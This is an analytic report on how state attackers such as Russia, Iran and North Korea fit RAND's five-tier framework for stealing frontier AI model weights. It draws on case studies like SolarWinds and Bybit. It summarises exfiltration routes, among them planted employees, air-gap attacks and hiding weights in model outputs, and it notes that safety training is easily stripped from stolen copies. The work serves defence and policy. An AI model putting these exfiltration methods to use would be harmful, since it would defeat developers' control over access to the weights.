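# Where Russia, Iran and North Korea fall in attacker-tier frameworks for AI weight security

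## Weight theft and why attackers are sorted into tiers

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. The finished weights hold the model's capabilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Security specialists call unauthorised copying of weights exfiltration.

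The companies that build the most advanced AI models, and the governments that watch them, want to know which attackers could steal a model's weights. Several frameworks therefore sort attackers into tiers, from hobbyists to the best-resourced state operations. Most of these frameworks name no countries, so readers must infer where Russia, Iran and North Korea belong, and whether any of them belongs in the same tier as China.

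### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words).

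The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, as well as the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and an attacker might also infer it from the weights.

Theft matters for safety because a developer's safeguards mostly depend on its control over access to the model. Customers normally use a model through an online interface, where the company can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this once a copy is on someone else's machines. A stolen copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is easy to remove. The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* cites research in which a relatively small number of further training examples removed such safeguards and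 left the model's capabilities intact. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND team, said in an interview that once an actor has the weights, almost nothing stops it from abusing the model (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. RAND noted that by 2024, a model among the best of its day had leaked irretrievably at least once and arguably twice. Its references suggest these were a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both appeared openly on the internet, so the leaks were public. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

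Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and guarding particular copies then achieves nothing. The rest of this report therefore covers only weights that developers have decided to keep private.

### Why defenders have to choose

RAND listed 38 attack vectors for weight theft, in nine groups. An attack vector is a route an attacker can use to get closer to the weights. Some routes exploit software flaws. Others go through a supplier whose product the company installs, an employee who takes a bribe, or a spy who applies for a job. Defending against them all is hard because strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with a well-secured network can still lose the weights to a member of staff.

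Even a diligent defender will struggle to block some routes. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so the defender has no update to install. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any time. Nevo said in the interview that machine-learning software is more prone to such flaws than most, because the industry has built it in a hurry on top of sprawling outside components.

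Employees pose a similar difficulty, as an example from Nevo shows. Suppose that 50 people can read the full weights, and that the company is 98 percent sure of each of them. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of a leak. With ten people, the chance of a leak falls to about 18 percent. The exact figures are unreliable, because the 98 percent is a guess and real employees' choices are not independent, but restricting access does reduce the risk. It also slows work, since each researcher or engineer who loses access must use a slower, more restricted channel. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut access to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

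The strongest defences cost far more than that. The top level of RAND's scale includes weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security and hardware from only the most trusted sources. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level. A few of the experts thought that RAND's middle level would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously slow the best-resourced states, so any promise of complete protection deserves suspicion. *AI Security Priorities* still ranked defence against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in the field in mid-2026. Security reviews in December put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

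A developer has to decide which attackers it will try to stop and which it accepts that it cannot stop for now. Most companies make most security decisions privately. RAND argues for public tiers because a stolen frontier model could hurt people far outside the company, and policymakers cannot judge a security plan if each company describes attackers in its own terms. RAND pairs five tiers of attacking operation with five levels of defence, and several developers have published standards that commit them to stopping some kinds of attacker but exclude many state attackers.

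### Capability, intent, opportunity and harm

The UK government's *Cyber Primer*, an introduction for military staff, breaks an attacker's threat level into three factors.

- **Capability** is what the attacker is able to do: its skilled people, money, tools and stock of software flaws.
- **Intent** is whether it wants to act against this target, given the cost and the risk of getting caught.
- **Opportunity** is whether it has an opening, such as an unpatched server or a recruit inside the company.

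The primer warns that a capability may exist without the intent or opportunity to use it, and that keeping one ready uses up resources. It describes intent as the most critical of the three factors. Intent is also hard to establish, since governments rarely announce what they plan to steal and analysts often have to infer it from past behaviour.

Weight theft calls for a fourth factor, harm, which is what the attacker could do with the weights. This depends partly on what the defender fears, and Nevo separates two concerns. One is a race between countries for the best AI. In that case, a stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, although the thief may still end up years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The other is that someone will use the model for something terrible, which remains possible even if a better model arrives a few months later.

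Harm also tracks capability less closely than one might expect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of research know-how, such as a better training method. Know-how is worth most to a thief who already has the computing power, data and engineers to train a large model, whereas a weight file can be used immediately, without further research. A state far too poor to build a frontier model could therefore still get a good deal of use out of a stolen one, though the number of chips it owns would limit how many copies it could run. A thief with no use for what it has stolen can also sell it to somebody better equipped. The study raises this possibility for know-how, but it applies equally to weights.

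Published ratings do not always separate these factors. RAND lists its feasibility scores for attack vectors under capability, but defines them as estimates of the chance that the flaw exists in the target, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to do so. The scores therefore include opportunity and some intent as well as capability. UK government guidance on threat assessments separates the factors more carefully by recommending that each actor's motivation, intent and capability be recorded individually, alongside an overall rating from very low to very high.

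Russia and North Korea illustrate why this matters. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a back door in updates to widely used software. According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations installed the update. The attackers then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access. Analysts attribute the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. North Korea's best-known recent operations are thefts for money. US intelligence believes that it "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025, as New Kerala's *US Intel Warns* reports.

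SolarWinds is a reason to rank Russia above North Korea on capability, at least for long, quiet intrusions. North Korea might rank higher on intent, because it steals for revenue and so has a motive to take any file it can sell, while a Russian service that collects diplomatic secrets may not want to use a good operation on an AI company. Opportunity would favour whichever country had someone working for the developer. Russia could presumably do more harm by putting a stolen model to wider military and intelligence use, unless North Korea sold its copy to a buyer with worse plans. Apart from the SolarWinds comparison, these rankings are suppositions, but they are plausible enough to show that a single "threat level" for each country would hide most of what a defender needs to know.

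### Three states and two shortcuts

A state actor is a government agency, or a group working for one, that carries out cyber or espionage operations. This category has no clear boundary. According to the *Cyber Primer*, people and capabilities move freely between states, their proxies and criminal groups, which also makes it hard to tell who was behind a given attack.

Russia's three main services in this field are the GRU (military intelligence), the SVR (foreign intelligence) and the FSB (domestic security). Iran works chiefly through the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security. North Korea's operations centre on the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency, which Western governments link to the hacking group Lazarus.

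RAND's tier definitions do not mention Russia, Iran or North Korea. The definition of the highest tier refers to "the world's most capable nation-states" without listing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions two years later without adding any names. Any placement of Russia, Iran or North Korea is therefore an inference, based on comparing what is publicly known of a state's operations with the people, time, money, infrastructure and access that each tier describes.

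The public record can understate a state's capability. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state's known operations therefore establish only the minimum it can do, and a state with no known operation of the highest kind may have run one that went undetected or undisclosed.

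Given this uncertainty, a developer or policymaker might take one of two shortcuts. The first is to put all states in a single category. This appeals to a company whose current security would not stop a serious state operation anyway, because ranking governments seems to have little practical use if the company can't defend against any of them. It also lets the company avoid judging foreign intelligence services on little evidence.

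The other shortcut is to leave Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the threat model on the ground that China is the main concern. Evidence supports the premise. The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI (Defense One, 2026). In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). China also has a structural advantage in zero-days. Nevo describes regulations that require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its own offensive hackers.

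Still, the premise alone does not establish the conclusion. The September advisory is about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's without taking the weights. The strongest competitor in AI is also not necessarily the only state able or willing to steal weights, and Defense One's account lists Russia, Iran and North Korea beside China among the enduring threats to the United States.

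The two shortcuts also rest on different assumptions, so different evidence bears on them. Grouping all states together assumes that the gaps in their capabilities are too small to change what a defender should build. Leaving out Russia, Iran and North Korea can also rest on capability, if they are too weak to steal the weights, or it can rest on a belief that they do not want the weights or could do little with them. A developer that relies on that belief is depending on those governments' intentions, which can change much faster than the developer can change its data centres.

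## How RAND's five operational capacity levels work

RAND divides attackers into five operational capacity (OC) levels, numbered OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes each level by the resources behind a single attack: the people and their skills, the time they spend, their budget, their existing infrastructure and any access they start with.

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
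|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
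| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several fields, including hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

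The figures are rough upper limits. Each definition covers operations about as capable as the one described, or less capable, so a state-backed team of 40 people with $3 million belongs in OC4. RAND treats the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and the steps between them are uneven. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC5 is therefore very wide, and a $50 million operation, which is too big for OC4, falls in the same tier as a $1 billion one.

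The budget covers only the operation itself, not the tools and infrastructure a state already has. RAND points out that reusing these for one more attack costs a state far less than developing them did. A $10 million operation may therefore draw on assets worth much more than that.

Differential cryptanalysis is a well-known example from cryptography of expertise "years ahead" of the public. The technique, which could break most ciphers of its day, became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it then. For more than a decade, anyone who relied on public knowledge to design a cipher didn't know to defend against it.

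RAND combines all these resources into a single scale on which each tier can do everything the tiers below it can do. This is true by definition. RAND did not test it, and real attackers may not fit it. RAND acknowledges the simplification and advises readers to pick the tier that best fits an operation and adjust their defences where the attacker differs from it.

The simplification hides large differences between attackers in OC3, which includes both criminal hacking groups and insiders, such as a senior researcher who decides to steal the model. The hacking groups have skills and equipment, while the researcher already has access to the building and systems. RAND puts them together because a robust defence against either requires similar investment.

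### Operations rather than countries

The tiers classify operations, so one attacker can appear in several. RAND places experienced hackers in OC1 when they attack indiscriminately, and capable hacker groups in OC2 when the attack is untargeted or a low priority. The same must be true of governments. If a spy agency spends a week trying leaked passwords on a thousand companies, that is an OC1 or OC2 operation, even if the agency is capable of more. Calling a country "OC4" is shorthand for the highest tier it can reach.

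The tier titles cause confusion because they sound like lists of actors. RAND describes them as intuitive examples and states that the written definition supersedes the title. A small intelligence service that puts ten people and $500,000 into an attack, without using any special state powers, is running an OC3 operation even though it is not a crime syndicate. A criminal gang could reach OC4 if a government gave it legal cover and enough support. RAND also words the OC4 title inconsistently, referring to "leading" institutions in its definitions and "major" ones in its table of scores, though a country might easily fit only one of those descriptions.

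Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that OC4 is the most that most countries can do, but that for a few extremely capable ones it is "their day to day". He named Russia and China as states with many groups of this kind, which work on goals such as taking out Ukraine's electrical grid or stealing commercial secrets. The state wants these operations to succeed, but it is not a disaster if they are caught. Nevo called them the "quantity-over-quality version" of what a very capable state does, and compared them to a country's army, with OC5 as its special operations units.

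He also gave large Russian cybercrime groups as an example of OC3. Nevo's comments suggest that he would count the Russian state among those that can reach OC5, though he did not say so outright, so Russian actors may fall at two different tiers. He placed neither Iran nor North Korea in that part of the interview. His headcounts were looser than the written ones (hundreds of people for OC4, thousands for OC5), so the written figures of 100 and 1,000 are best read as approximate.

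In its written definition of OC4, RAND adds that the top cyber-capable nations can execute such operations more than 100 times a year. It gives no source for this number. The closest evidence it cites is press reporting, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but RAND does not say how large those operations were.

Even a rough estimate of how many operations a state can run each year is useful. At the upper limits of OC4, 100 operations a year would take $1 billion and 10,000 people. A state with that capacity can attack an AI company without giving up much else. A state that can manage only three or four such operations a year has to choose its targets carefully, although any one of its attacks may be just as dangerous. If neither state can reach OC5, both have OC4 as their highest tier, and a defender can't tell from the tier alone which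 is more likely to attack.

### The matching security levels

RAND pairs each tier with a security level, SL1 to SL5. For each level, it also describes a benchmark, which is the minimum set of measures it estimates is needed to stop that tier.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication |
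| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Good industry practice without gaps, weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, critical protections in hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
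| SL5 | Most top-priority operations (OC5) | Protection equal to that for top-secret material, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises so quickly because of zero-days. An attacker with one or two may get through one or two layers and fail at the next, but Nevo said in the interview that layered defence becomes very hard against an attacker with 50 or 100.

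RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the lower security levels. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacks, whereas an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also presents the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not a compliance standard, so a company that meets every SL4 benchmark has not proved that it can stop OC4 operations.

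A system that stops most operations may still not stop a state that tries repeatedly. If a system defeats 80 percent of standard operations and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender, but a state that can run 100 operations a year can try again.

### What the feasibility scores measure

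RAND also estimated each of the five tiers' chance of success with each of 38 attack vectors, on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent.

Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with security at about SL1. If a vector is meant to overcome a particular defence, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. The score for breaking into an air-gapped network, for example, assumes that the network has no connection to the outside world. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if it is only one of several steps.

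The scores are therefore not probabilities of theft. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only 34 percent of the time. But an attacker can choose among many routes, which raises the odds.

The useful comparison for telling one state from another is between OC4 and OC5. The first six rows below have the widest gap between these tiers, at two points. The last two rows are for contrast.

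| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Attacks through leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation itself has approved | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
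| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A standard operation has a 40 to 60 percent chance of getting a useful agent hired, and a top-priority one has better than 80 percent. For air-gapped networks, the chance is 20 to 40 percent for a standard operation and 60 to 80 percent for a top-priority one.

Of the remaining 32 vectors, 18 show a gap of one point and 14 show none. Those 14 include much of what people think of as hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing exposed passwords and corrupting a supplier's code. Nine vectors already score 5 at OC4. The extra capacity of OC5 therefore hardly matters against an ordinary technology company, because OC4 is more than enough. It matters once a company has closed the easy routes and an attacker needs a spy on the staff or a way across an air gap.

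Adding up the whole table gives a rough measure of the distance between tiers. The total rises by 30 points from OC3 to OC4 and by another 30 from OC4 to OC5, or about 0.8 points per vector each time. By this measure, a standard state operation (OC4) is as far below a top-priority one (OC5) as it is above a criminal syndicate (OC3), which counts against putting all states in one category. The sum is crude because it counts an armed break-in the same as a phishing email, and because an attacker may need only one good route. Physical intrusion, human intelligence and unusual ways into networks account for 20 of the 30 points between OC4 and OC5.

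The scores also influence the security level at which each defence appears. RAND generally assigns a measure to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it is meant to block. Candidate placement scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 at OC4, so defences against planted employees start at SL4. SL3 includes an insider-threat programme that might also catch a planted agent, but the definition of SL3 does not require it to.

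Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and above 1 for OC4, OC5 or both. RAND counts eight in its text, possibly because it left out military takeover, which rises above 1 only at OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and its own staff could reasonably ignore all nine.

RAND describes the scores in two inconsistent ways, which affects how to apply them to a country. A note under the table describes each score as the chance of success for an arbitrary actor from the tier, while the fuller explanation describes it as the chance for whichever actor in the tier is best at that attack. If the fuller explanation is right, a state that can mount OC4 operations but has few spies abroad would score below 3 on candidate placement, because the tier's score would reflect a state that specialises in it.

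### Where the scores came from

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight in information security), six government national security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two insider threat specialists. The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the results.

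Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not calculated averages. RAND overruled an expert only when evidence contradicted the claim, such as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a tier but attackers in that tier had already carried it out several times.

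The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about supply chains, physical intrusion, human intelligence and unusual network access. The last three account for most of the gap between OC4 and OC5, so the experts agreed least about the part of the table that would separate a very capable state from a merely capable one.

In the interview, Nevo explained that there is less evidence about attacks at higher levels. Defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year. They see fewer OC3 attacks, though enough to understand them reasonably well, and above that level he described "huge uncertainty". He still rejected both extremes of expert opinion. Past breaches show that standard industry practice does not stop the most capable states, but saying that nothing can stop them goes slightly too far, because countries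 are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

The scores are also from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five that are specific to AI systems.

### What RAND reports about particular states

RAND assigns no country to a tier, but it gives figures for a few countries to show how large state operations can be. North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. RAND infers from FBI Director Christopher Wray's 2023 testimony that China has more than 175,000 hackers. For the United States, it cites at least $3.7 billion for military cyber operations in 2020, with a further $2.6 billion for training. None of the figures listed are for Russia or Iran.

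These numbers can't be used to rank the three countries, because one is a number of people and the others are amounts of money. The North Korean figure is also weak evidence, because it comes from a 2015 BBC article about a defector's warnings. If it is accurate, it would pay for 40 to 80 standard operations a year at the full $10 million each, but some of the money presumably goes to staff, training and equipment shared across operations. Even the upper estimate would not cover a $1 billion operation in a single year, although it could over several.

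RAND seems more likely to have been collecting whatever public numbers it could find than placing North Korea in the top group, OC5. The position of the figures might suggest otherwise, because RAND presents them as signs of the scale of "highly resourced state actors" and equates highly resourced operations with OC5 in the next paragraph. But a large total budget does not show that a state has ever put 1,000 specialists on one target.

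### How later work has changed the scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker tiers and add a second set of defences, insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), for protecting research know-how. The new levels build on the original security levels for weights, but a company can aim for a different level for each asset. In their example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it judges that attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

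They consulted 20 experts and list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or getting one to reveal information in conversation. An idea that fits into a sentence is much easier to take than a file of several terabytes, so weak attackers can achieve more. The experts considered some routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, feasible even for OC1. The threat from a given tier can therefore depend on what it is trying to steal.

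These experts disagreed partly along career lines. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. If the same was true in 2024, the uncertainty about OC4 and OC5 may exist partly because few experts have seen such operations from the inside.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) changed the security levels more. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese projects race to build advanced AI and China steals an American model. Dean keeps RAND's attacker tiers but redefines the levels for weights. To reach a given level, a system must have a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching tier to steal the weights in under two months. RAND's definitions contain neither number. The 95 percent standard is stricter than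 RAND's "likely", but the time limit makes the defender's job easier, since RAND gives an OC4 operation a year and an OC5 operation several. Dean still mentions operations of a year or more when describing those attackers, and it is not clear how these fit into two months.

Dean calls the new levels WSL1 to WSL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same abbreviation for RAND's original levels, so "WSL4" can refer to two different standards. Dean also summarises OC4 as more than 100 such operations a year "globally", which reads like a worldwide total. RAND was describing what the top nations can do, and Nevo's interview remarks indicate that he meant 100 for each nation.

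Whether a defence is sufficient can depend on how long the attacker is assumed to have. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence meant to help developers move from SL3 to SL4. It addresses an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a model and smuggles the weights out by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. The defence compares those answers with what the model should have produced, which leaves much less room to hide anything. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte of answers a day, the paper estimates that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. An attacker who needed 200 days would miss Dean's two-month limit but would still finish within the year that RAND allows for a standard operation.

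## Placing Russia, Iran and North Korea on RAND's scale

Placing a country on RAND's scale means comparing each of its documented operations with the tier definitions. This is difficult because no government publishes the headcount or budget of its hacking operations. Investigators can usually work out how long the attackers had access and what tools and servers they used. Sometimes they can tell whether the operation needed something that only a state can provide. They have to infer the number of people from the amount of work, and the cost from the number of people.

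The damage an operation does is a poor guide to its tier. Two or three people can do enormous harm if the company they attack is careless, and an operation that takes a thousand specialists years to carry out may go unnoticed.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds operation of 2019 and 2020 is probably the most demanding Russian intrusion with a detailed public history. *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign* (Chesney, 2021) dates the SVR's access to the company's software-building system to early September 2019 at the latest, and possibly to that January. In the autumn the SVR inserted harmless code into the product to see whether anyone would notice. Nobody did, but the SVR kept experimenting for months and added the real back door only in February 2020. SolarWinds then delivered it to about 18,000 customers in routine updates. After a few months the SVR covered its tracks at SolarWinds and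 turned to the customers it cared about.

The back door lay idle for about two weeks on each customer's network, and it shut down if it found security products it could not disable. The SVR often removed the back door from networks it had no interest in, because every extra victim raised the risk of discovery. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation. Its chief executive at the time, Kevin Mandia, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that he thought the attackers cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission.

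Counts of the organisations that the SVR went on to exploit differ widely. Mandia told the senators that Microsoft could see about 60 and that the government reportedly knew of about 100. SecurityWeek reported that SolarWinds counted fewer than 100 of its own customers, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there were more than 200. The counts probably cover different things. Some victims did not use SolarWinds software, and Chesney notes that US investigators were looking into cases where the SVR might have got in by guessing passwords. Even 60 intrusions were a lot of work, because people ran each one by hand. They also controlled each victim from separate internet addresses, according to George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds hired to investigate.

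The size of the team is the most disputed figure. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the hearing that company staff had analyzed the engineering steps they could see and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had taken part. The security researcher Robert Graham replied on his blog, Errata Security (2021), that the true number was probably below 100. He argued that reproducing a finished piece of work takes about ten times the effort of creating it, because hackers can write whatever suits them and build on lucky results, while a company trying to reproduce their work has to match an exact specification.

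Neither man had inside knowledge of the SVR. Graham's factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and he counts only engineers, not the people who chose the targets, managed the servers and read the stolen email. Microsoft was itself a victim, and a larger attacking team would make it look less careless. A rough guess that fits the visible work is a total of between 100 and a few hundred people.

No reliable cost figure is public either. RAND's OC4 limits work out to $100,000 per person per year. At that rate, 100 people working from September 2019 to the discovery in December 2020 would have cost about $12.5 million, slightly above the OC4 limit, and 1,000 people would have cost about $125 million, well inside OC5. Russian salaries are lower than American ones, so the true cost was probably lower for any given headcount.

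The campaign showed great skill, but it was not clearly "years ahead" of public knowledge, which the OC5 definition requires. Kurtz pointed out that in 2017 a researcher had documented one of its most sophisticated techniques, a way of forging logins to cloud services. Once inside its chosen targets, the SVR relied on a customised version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing a company's own defences. Tampering with the software-building process was more original, and Mandia thought the same method would work on other companies. But going through a supplier does not by itself require a top-priority operation. Nevo and colleagues score attacks through a company's services and equipment at 4 out of 5 even for OC3.

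The SolarWinds operation can therefore be classed as OC4 with high confidence. It lasted longer than the OC4 figure and may have involved more people, which puts it near the boundary with OC5, but the public evidence is not enough to class it as OC5.

### The intrusion into Microsoft's email

The same Russian group broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023, and the company detected it on 12 January 2024. According to Microsoft (2024), the attackers tried common passwords until one opened an old test account, then used that account's permissions to reach the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They were at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them. In guidance for other companies, Microsoft (2024) added that the account had no multifactor authentication, and that the attackers had tried only a few passwords on a limited number of accounts,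 which makes this kind of attack harder to spot.

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. By March, the company had found that the attackers had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, according to *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024), a post by the blogger Dissent that quotes Microsoft. The attackers were also trying passwords and other secrets they had found in the messages.

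Microsoft has published no estimate of the team's size or the operation's cost. Guessing passwords is within reach of amateurs, and RAND gives it a score of 2 even at OC1. Searching executives' email for secrets and using those secrets to move deeper into the company takes more people and discipline, so OC3 is the best fit for the whole operation, with moderate confidence. The attackers went unnoticed for several weeks. An intelligence service capable of SolarWinds evidently also runs much cheaper operations, and this one worked against one of the world's largest technology companies.

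Neither case is publicly known to have involved spies or physical access, but Russia uses both. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four GRU officers in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The attempt failed, but it shows that Russian military intelligence will send a team abroad to attack a network at close range. That kind of operation fits the mix of professions that RAND describes at OC4.

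### Reference points for the top of the scale

Stuxnet is the best public example of an OC5 operation. The program damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Press investigations attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the program had to reach them on portable devices. It exploited four zero-days in Windows and caused damage only when it found the particular equipment that Natanz used. Building it required detailed intelligence about the plant, and reporters have described tests on replica centrifuges. The years of preparation, the spying and the special test equipment match the OC5 definition closely enough to place Stuxnet there with high confidence, although estimates of its cost vary widely and no reliable headcount exists.

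Graham argued that it is easy to get into some organisation by some route, but very hard to get into a particular one by a particular route. SolarWinds therefore impressed him less than Stuxnet, which had a single target. In SolarWinds, the SVR's back door reached 18,000 organisations, and the SVR could pick the most useful.

Weight theft is closer to Stuxnet than to SolarWinds in its number of possible targets, because only a handful of companies hold the weights of frontier models. The SVR's success against some of the 18,000 organisations exposed through SolarWinds does not prove that it could get into a particular AI developer. It is some evidence that it could, since the victims included Microsoft and FireEye, which had far better security than an average company. A state that would accept any frontier model also has a few targets to choose from, whereas Stuxnet had one.

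Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telephone and internet companies, is a useful comparison for China. In a joint advisory in August 2025, US and allied agencies traced the campaign back to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese technology companies that supply China's intelligence services. The FBI counted victims in about 80 countries. In the United States, the hackers also reached systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Still, the advisory reported that the hackers were succeeding with publicly known software flaws and that investigators had not seen them use zero-days.

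We can say with high confidence that Salt Typhoon meets OC4 because of its duration, its geographical spread and its use of several contractors. Counted as one campaign, it may exceed the OC4 limits on people and money, but it probably consisted of many smaller operations. It also gave China access to telephone networks that it can use in later operations. RAND scores eavesdropping and wiretaps at 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and a state with that access has already done much of the work for such attacks.

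On these cases alone, the best documented Russian operation is about as demanding as the Chinese one. China's advantage comes more from its much larger workforce and the supply of software flaws that its reporting law provides. Neither operation was as precise as Stuxnet, although both governments may well have run better operations that nobody has found.

### North Korea's thefts and supply-chain attacks

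In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft up to that time. The FBI attributed it to North Korea within days. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Bybit required several employees to approve each large transfer and managed the approvals through an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the hackers compromised the laptop of a Safe{Wallet} developer, one of the very few people with elevated access, on 4 February, probably by tricking the developer into downloading a fake stock-trading project. They then took over active logins to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account, which let them avoid multifactor authentication, and stole the cryptocurrency 17 days after the first compromise.

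The Bybit theft meets OC3 with high confidence, despite the amount stolen. RAND describes OC3 as ten experienced professionals working for a few months, and such a team could have carried out the known steps: finding the right developer, deceiving that person and understanding the approval system well enough to abuse it. Nobody has published the hackers' headcount or expenses. State support matters most after the theft, since the hackers face no risk of arrest at home and the government can organise the laundering. There is a case for OC4, because legal cover is one of the state resources in that definition, but the operation does not seem to have needed 100 people or a year.

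The theft increased what North Korea could spend on later operations. On paper, it brought in more than the $1 billion limit for an OC5 operation, but launderers take a share and the regime has other uses for the money.

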